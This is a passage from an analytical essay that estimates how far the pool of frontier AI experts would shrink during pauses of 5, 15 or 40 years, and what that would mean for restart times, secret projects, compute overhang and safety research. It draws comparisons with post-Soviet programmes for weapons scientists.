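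- r is the share of those people who would return.
- s is the average share of skill that the returning people retain.
- n is the number of newcomers available at the end.
- w is a newcomer's average skill, as a share of a fully practised expert's.

The shares in this example are made up, but the starting pool of 5,000 people is Scher and colleagues' rough figure for technical staff at the top AI companies. If the three shares were 0.97, 0.63 and 0.5 after 15 years, the pool would be equivalent to about 1,530 fully practised people. If they were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.3 after 40 years, it would be equivalent to about 160. Neither result includes newcomers.

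It is easy to count the same loss twice in this formula. Studies of how many scientists stop publishing usually include those who died or retired, so using these studies' rates for r would remove those people twice. Setting s to the 4% of experience that Benkard found Lockheed lost each month would cause a similar problem, because some of that loss came from workers changing jobs.

The formula may also overstate the loss if the shares are related. People who stayed closest to AI would probably keep the most skill and be the most eager to return, so the average returner would have kept more skill than the average member of the original group.

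### The pool after 5, 15 and 40 years

The next table replaces the made-up shares with estimates based on the evidence about ageing, careers and forgetting. Each cell gives the low, middle and high values.

| Input | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive and of working age | 97 / 99 / 99% | 90 / 92 / 93% | 6 / 20 / 38% |
| Would return | 77 / 90 / 100% | 46 / 74 / 100% | 13 / 45 / 100% |
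| Skill retained, cap only | 44 / 78 / 96% | 38 / 70 / 94% | 35 / 65 / 92% |
| Skill retained, cap and research limits | 17 / 56 / 88% | 6 / 41 / 81% | 2 / 30 / 76% |

The low values assume that people retire at 65 and that 5% a year leave for good. The middle values assume 70 and 2%, and the high values assume 75 and no permanent departures. Some people would probably delay retirement for a restart.

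The last row extends the earlier power-law estimates for people who do related technical work but no frontier training. With only a cap, each person would keep using a third of their skill in the low estimate, half in the middle one and two-thirds in the high one, and the rest would fade on the same curve. Two-thirds is a sensible upper value because people can practise four of the six major parts of a training run on a small cluster. The middle value is lower because some experts wouldn't find such work.

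The numbers of newcomers are guesses. With only a cap, the low case has 50 people a year learning enough to be useful in a restart, with a third of an expert's skill. The middle case has 200 with half the skill, and the high case has 500 with two-thirds. With research limits, the low case has no newcomers, the middle case has 20 a year with a quarter of the skill, and the high case has 50 with half. Even 500 a year would be a steep fall from recent hiring.

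Starting with 3,000, 7,500 or 15,000 people gives these effective pools:

| Length of pause | Rules | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | cap only | 1,100 | 5,700 | 16,000 |
| 5 years | cap and research limits | 380 | 3,800 | 13,000 |
| 15 years | cap only | 650 | 4,900 | 18,000 |
| 15 years | cap and research limits | 75 | 2,200 | 12,000 |
| 40 years | cap only | 280 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
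| 40 years | cap and research limits | under 1 | 330 | 5,300 |

The low and high columns are unlikely, because every input would have to be at its worst or best at the same time.

These figures describe the first day back, before anyone has retrained. After 15 years with research limits, for example, the middle estimate of 2,200 includes about 5,100 returning veterans, counted at 41% of their old skill. If most of them relearned quickly, the effective pool could double without any new recruits.

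### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values. It assumes a pause with both a cap and research limits.

| Input changed | Pool after 15 years | Pool after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 330 |
| Starting number | 900–4,300 | 210–540 |
| Retirement age | 2,100–2,200 | 190–510 |
| Permanent career changes | 1,400–2,900 | 190–580 |
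| Skill retained | 370–4,200 | 140–640 |
| Newcomers | 2,100–2,400 | 200–850 |

For a pause of 15 years, forgetting affects the size of the pool most. The pool is 11 times as large under the high estimate of retained skill as under the low estimate. Retirement makes almost no difference because today's experts are so young.

After 40 years, newcomers affect the size of the pool about as much as forgetting does. With only a cap, they matter far more, supplying about 2,600 of the 3,000 people in the middle estimate. To make the pool disappear, a government would therefore have to stop people from learning the work, as well as wait for today's experts to grow old. The draft's ban on teaching prohibited research would help stop them, although people could still learn older methods on approved runs.

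A study of how much engineers forget would narrow the 15-year estimate more than another count of the workforce would. Researchers could use records of old training runs to test people who left frontier laboratories two or three years ago, and compare their results with those of colleagues who stayed.

### How long would a restart take?

The restart time is the time from the decision to resume until someone has trained a model that matches the old frontier. A team has to gather its people, let them relearn the work, and then do trial runs and the final training run. The estimates below are judgements, and they assume that working data centres exist and that engineers can still use today's AI models.

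| Pause and rules | Gather team | Relearn | Trial and final runs | Total | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, cap only | 2 months | 1 month | 6 months | 9 months | 6–18 months |
| 15 years, cap only | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months–2 years |
| 40 years, cap only | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 1¾ years | 1–4 years |
| 5 years, cap and research limits | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months–2 years |
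| 15 years, cap and research limits | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 1¾ years | 1–4 years |
| 40 years, cap and research limits | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year | 4 years | 2–10 years |

Relearning takes much longer in the last row because the team would be mostly people in their late sixties and newcomers, and the newcomers would still need a year or two of practice on large runs.

If a pause banned only large training runs, the restart time could be zero, because better methods might let a legal run match the old frontier before the pause ended. Growth in computing power could also speed up a restart. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause delays a laboratory's later work by less than the length of the pause, because the laboratory's computing power grows while it waits.

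The MIRI draft would limit that growth by banning research into better chips and allowing caps on chip production. But the research ban could make a restart easier, because old training code might still run if factories kept making chips like today's. Under a simple cap, engineers would probably have to adapt that code to new hardware.

Almost all the middle estimates are far above the smallest workable team, which is probably about 50 people and at most about 200. Even the 330 people left after 40 years of research limits could staff one team, and perhaps six if the old code still worked. If the pool were divided among countries as it is today, China would have about 55 of the 330, barely enough for a team of its own.

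A team needs one or two people who have worked on very large runs, and they could be harder to find. Suppose one in 20 of today's staff has that experience. In the middle case, about 675 of the original staff would be willing and able to return after 40 years, and about 34 of them would have it. In the low case, only 23 would return, and there might be one such person among them or none.

So only a very long and strict pause could leave too few people for a restart, and a five-year pause almost certainly would not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a pause of that length in its *AI 2040* scenario, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), that pause would run from 2035 to 2040 and begin once AI matched top human experts. By then AI could presumably do much of the restart work, so the number of human experts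 would matter even less than it would today.

### Secret work and countries outside the agreement

The estimates so far assume that everyone obeys the rules. People who broke the rules would keep practicing their skills, and could become more valuable every year as the experts who obeyed forgot theirs.

Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If effort is proportional to the number of people, that equals 75 to 750 of today's 7,500 technical staff. Most of them would probably be scattered, but even the low figure is larger than the middle estimate of the smallest workable team.

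Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A secret project would need many more chips to test its ideas at full scale, and those are harder to hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that manufacturers have made about 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, but inspectors could not fully rule it out, and a cluster of 10,000 would be even harder to rule out.

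A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40% of its theoretical speed could repeat Meta's Llama 3 run in just under four months:

3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (10,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days

A hidden team could therefore keep practising at a useful scale, although a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take it about ten months. If it trained replacements for those who left, after 40 years it might have the only people in the world with recent experience of a large run. It could then resume openly long before anyone else was ready.

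Tracking people with the relevant expertise may be easier than finding chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests tracking them to check that they aren't working on secret national projects. This should work well in the first few years, when almost all of these people are already known, but later it could miss people trained within a secret project.

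It could also miss AI systems that do the research. Scher expects such systems to do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement starts. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, so a secret project might need only a few experts to supervise them.

Researchers in countries outside the agreement could keep practising frontier AI development openly. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

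Gan's model gives a longer delay, with a rival that starts six months behind taking 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It takes that long because about four-fifths of the rival's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause for two years before the rival breaks the agreement, the rival needs only 5.7 months, because its computing power has kept growing. The model uses illustrative inputs and doesn't account for staff who forget or leave. Forgetting would probably lengthen the rival's catch-up time a little after a two-year pause, but it could matter much more after 15 years.

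The estimates for the worldwide pool would not hold if a large country stayed outside the agreement. If the roughly 1,250 frontier technical staff at Chinese developers kept working while everyone else accepted research limits for 15 years, the rest of the world's effective pool would fall to about 1,800. China could overtake it by adding only about 550 people, fewer than 40 a year.

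## Would a smaller pool make a restart safer?

A smaller pool of experts would slow a restart, which would make it safer if the pause had collapsed before anyone knew how to control stronger models. If the pause ended because researchers had solved that problem, the delay would only postpone the benefits.

The debate about pausing AI is mostly about chips, research methods and enforcement. Scher discusses expertise, but mainly because a smaller pool of experts would give inspectors fewer people to watch.

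### More warning and fewer rule-breakers

With a cap on training and limits on research, the middle estimate of the restart time rises from one year after a 5-year pause to four years after a 40-year pause. If a government left the agreement, its rivals could have up to three extra years to negotiate or prepare. But the extra delay applies only to getting back to the old frontier. Once a team has a model that good, it can use the model to help with the research, so a shortage of people matters less.

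A smaller pool could also staff fewer secret projects. With 50 people to a team, today's 7,500 frontier technical staff could fill 150 teams. The 2,200 left after 15 years of research limits could fill 44, and the 330 left after 40 years could fill six. Suppose each of n possible teams has a 1% chance of starting a secret project, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one project is:

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

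If each team independently had a 1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance that at least one would do so is 78% for 150 teams, 36% for 44 and 6% for six. The 1% is made up, but the assumption that teams decide independently is a bigger problem. Scher considers three kinds of rule-breaker: governments with secret data centres, established AI companies, and academics or others with few resources. The formula suits the last group best. A government needs only one team and can recruit it from whoever is left, so cutting the pool from 150 possible teams to six might barely hinder it.

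But recruiting could expose the project. Fifty people are 0.7% of a pool of 7,500 but 15% of a pool of 330, and colleagues would probably notice if that much of a small profession changed jobs. Scher suggests looking for suspicious hiring in financial records, using fake recruiters to catch willing researchers, and rewarding whistleblowers. America's financial regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Like tracking experts, these methods would work less well if AI systems did most of the research.

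### Better chips could replace some experts

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says there is an overhang when leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they were allowed to, especially by using more computing power. A pause could create a compute overhang if chips kept improving while large training runs were illegal.

One argument in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI assumed that chip performance at a given price would keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If all of that gain came from faster chips, repeating Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 GPUs, would take 1,024 chips after ten years and 64 after twenty. A team could then match an old model without knowing how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, which is one of the rarest skills in today's pool.

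Estimates of the overhang vary widely with the assumed rate of chip improvement. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* suggested that a given sum would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. If the computing power that sum buys doubled every 2.5 years instead, it would grow 2.3 times over the same pause.

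The essay distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful. The second claim is easier to defend, because showing harm also requires showing that a sudden jump in ability after a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress with no pause.

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, part of the 2023 debate, that restrictions on chips would gradually lose their effect. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips about ten times as expensive to produce, progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Barnett also thinks it may eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold above which the MIRI draft would ban training. His argument is about computing power and enforcement, and he assumes that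 somebody would still know how to do the training.

AI Impacts asks whether a developer that resumed large runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. Lost expertise would slow any catching up, making the jump less sudden. But the effect might be small, because after 15 years with only a cap on training, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power, while the effective pool of experts would have shrunk by only about a third. The MIRI draft's limits on chip research would reduce the overhang, and its limits on other research would shrink the pool further.

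*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) argues that overhang hardly matters, because fully automating AI research will speed up progress far more than overhang would. If so, the number of human experts will hardly matter either.

### Safety researchers would forget too

Safety researchers need many of the same skills as the people who build frontier models. Another argument against a pause in 2023 was that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on advanced models, and that a ban on stronger ones would stop this. On this view, researchers had no such models before GPT-3, so they spent those years on theory, much of which led nowhere.

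That argument is weaker now, because today's models are far more capable than those of 2023 and the MIRI draft would let people keep running them. Researchers could spend years testing those models and studying how they work. They would still lose practice at training a large model differently to make it safer.

Some people would rather pause later, when human-level AI could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a late pause would be harder to achieve. A late pause would also get little protection from a shrinking pool, as in the *AI 2040* scenario.

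An inexperienced team might also make more dangerous mistakes. A simple way to compare the risks is:

expected serious mistakes = number of large runs × chance of a serious mistake in each

If a smaller pool cut the number of runs by two-thirds but tripled the chance of a serious mistake in each, the expected number of serious mistakes would stay the same. Nobody has measured either effect. Most training errors only waste money and time. The worrying ones are errors of judgement, such as misreading a safety test and releasing a model that failed it. People who had never seen a frontier model fail a test would probably make more of these errors.

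### Would the remaining experts work in secret?

In a reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the blogger Anton Leicht argued that a pause would badly hurt AI companies financially but would not stop the pursuit of advanced AI. Governments and others would still know that advanced AI was possible, he argued, and might choose methods that inspectors would struggle to detect.

If secret projects kept 75 people (the low end of Scher's guess) fully in practice, those people would have about 3% of the world's usable expertise after 15 years of research limits, and 19% after 40 years. A shrinking pool could therefore leave much of the remaining skill with the people who had broken the rules. How likely this is depends partly on whether experts who lose their jobs would join such a project.

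### What happened to Soviet weapons scientists?

Western governments had a similar worry when the Soviet Union collapsed and weapons scientists lost much of their pay. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre to fund civilian research by these scientists. According to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*, the centre had spent over $860 million on projects with about 74,000 participants by 2012, or roughly $11,600 each. One of its aims was to retain Russian scientific talent, so it was trying to preserve the pool.

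The best evidence that money can do this comes from a private programme for basic researchers. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists. They qualified automatically if they had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared people just above and just below the three-paper cutoff. The grants more than doubled the number of papers recipients published and kept some of them from leaving science, especially outside Moscow. The final version of the study (Ganguli, 2017) found long-lasting effects.

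Those grants cost about $13 million in total. Such a small sum could make a difference because scientists' pay had collapsed, whereas AI engineers would have well-paid alternatives during a pause. If keeping each engineer cost $1 million a year, a reserve of 500 would cost $500 million a year.

The US Department of Energy ran its own programme for former weapons scientists from 1994. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) compared the department's claims and rules with records from a sample of projects.

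| Claim or rule | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| The programme had supported 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians | 54% of 6,453 people paid in 97 projects claimed no weapons experience |
| At least 60% of each project's participants should have relevant Soviet-era experience | 58 of the 97 projects fell short |
| The programme had created 2,790 long-term private jobs | the department did not check the figure, and one institute reported to have 350 of the jobs had employed only 160 people, mostly part-time |
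| The programme was for Soviet-era weapons scientists | 972 of the 6,453 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have done such work |

Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A programme meant to stop old skills from spreading was therefore helping to renew the workforce. There was also no plan to end it, although a senior Russian official said the country no longer needed it. The department accepted most of GAO's recommendations but rejected the one to reassess whether the programme was still necessary.

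Paying for civilian work did not guarantee that weapons work stopped. An earlier GAO review, described by the National Academies, warned that most scientists with grants from the international centre still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending the rest of their time on weapons.

It is hard to tell how much proliferation these programmes prevented. Ganguli cites a 2002–03 survey suggesting that Western aid made Russian scientists less likely to work for rogue states or terrorists. The danger was real in at least some cases. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, who had directed a Soviet biological research institute, was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. About 300 former Soviet bioweapons staff moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew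 how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

### Changing the pool on purpose

Governments could pay a supervised reserve of AI experts in the same way. A reserve would shorten the restart time, so governments would lose some of the warning that a smaller pool provides. But it would keep some of the most capable people away from secret projects and let inspectors know where they were. The Soviet programmes suggest that governments should check people's experience before paying them, and decide at the start when the payments will end.

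Moving experts to safety work, as Anthropic is doing with some of its staff, would also preserve much of their skill. If a government wanted that skill to fade, it would have to move the experts to jobs that had little to do with training models.

Restricting education would matter mainly in a very long pause. It would also close a route that emigration controls miss. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned about weapons technology at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Machine learning education would be much harder to restrict, because people all over the world already teach it for ordinary uses.

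Under a proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues across the leading American and Chinese laboratories promised the same. A website would publish the number of pledges from each laboratory without naming the laboratories. Participants could spend the walkout on leave or on safety research. The proposal acknowledges that they might lose their jobs, and that some foreign staff in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

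A walkout is meant to slow the race briefly and put pressure on governments. It would have little effect on the pool, since under the middle estimate a typical engineer would lose about 12% of their skill after six months away, and most would soon recover it.

A walkout that became permanent could leave less cautious people in charge. Suppose 40% of the 7,500 frontier technical staff are seriously worried about the risks, and half of those leave for good. The pool would shrink by a fifth, to 6,000, and the worried share would fall from 40% to 25%.

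### Personal freedom and lost benefits

All the compulsory ways to shrink the pool restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Scher's list of possible checks includes interviews, monitoring software on work computers and lie-detector tests. Scher notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable, and says some of the options might prove undesirable. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, so many people could face years of surveillance because of what they know.

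Barnett goes further, arguing that stopping better algorithms would mean policing what we usually treat as free speech, because they often come from small experiments and openly shared ideas. Governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI agreement would be much larger. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, but admits this is uncertain.

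One reply is that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or enforce them, rather than because they create a tyranny. If so, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to become oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

They also accept that it would give up useful AI. Barnett's examples of what could be lost in a long delay include great wealth and cures for diseases. There is little good evidence on the size of that loss. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much would be lost with each year of delay and had not seen a strong analysis.

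A smaller pool would add to these costs if the pause ended well. Let q be the chance that it ends too early, B the value of an extra year's delay in that case, and C the cost of an extra year's delay if it ends safely. The slower restart is worth having on balance if:

q × B > (1 − q) × C

If q is 25%, for example, B has to be more than three times C. People who expect uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction think B is enormous. Barnett expects most advanced AI to behave well by default, so on his view B is much smaller. He and they could therefore disagree about whether a smaller pool would be good, even if they agreed on how fast it would shrink.

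### Safety work keeps the skills alive

Safety research is the hardest problem for anyone who wants the pool to fade, because the pause is supposed to give safety researchers time to work, and that work would help preserve their skills. Suppose 1,000 of them spent the pause running approved experiments on small models and kept 70% of a frontier engineer's skill. They would be equivalent to 700 fully practised experts, more than twice the 330 in the middle estimate for 40 years of research limits. That is enough for 14 teams of 50, though they would still need a few people with experience of very large runs.

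Governments could try to separate the two kinds of skill by allowing research on existing models and small training runs while letting the ability to manage huge runs disappear. This might work for some years, but researchers would eventually have to test their safety methods on a larger model, and they would need the skills the pause had let fade.

The MIRI draft has the same difficulty. It suggests having a monitored project ready before the halt ends. That project would need experienced staff, so governments would have to keep or train some frontier experts during the halt.
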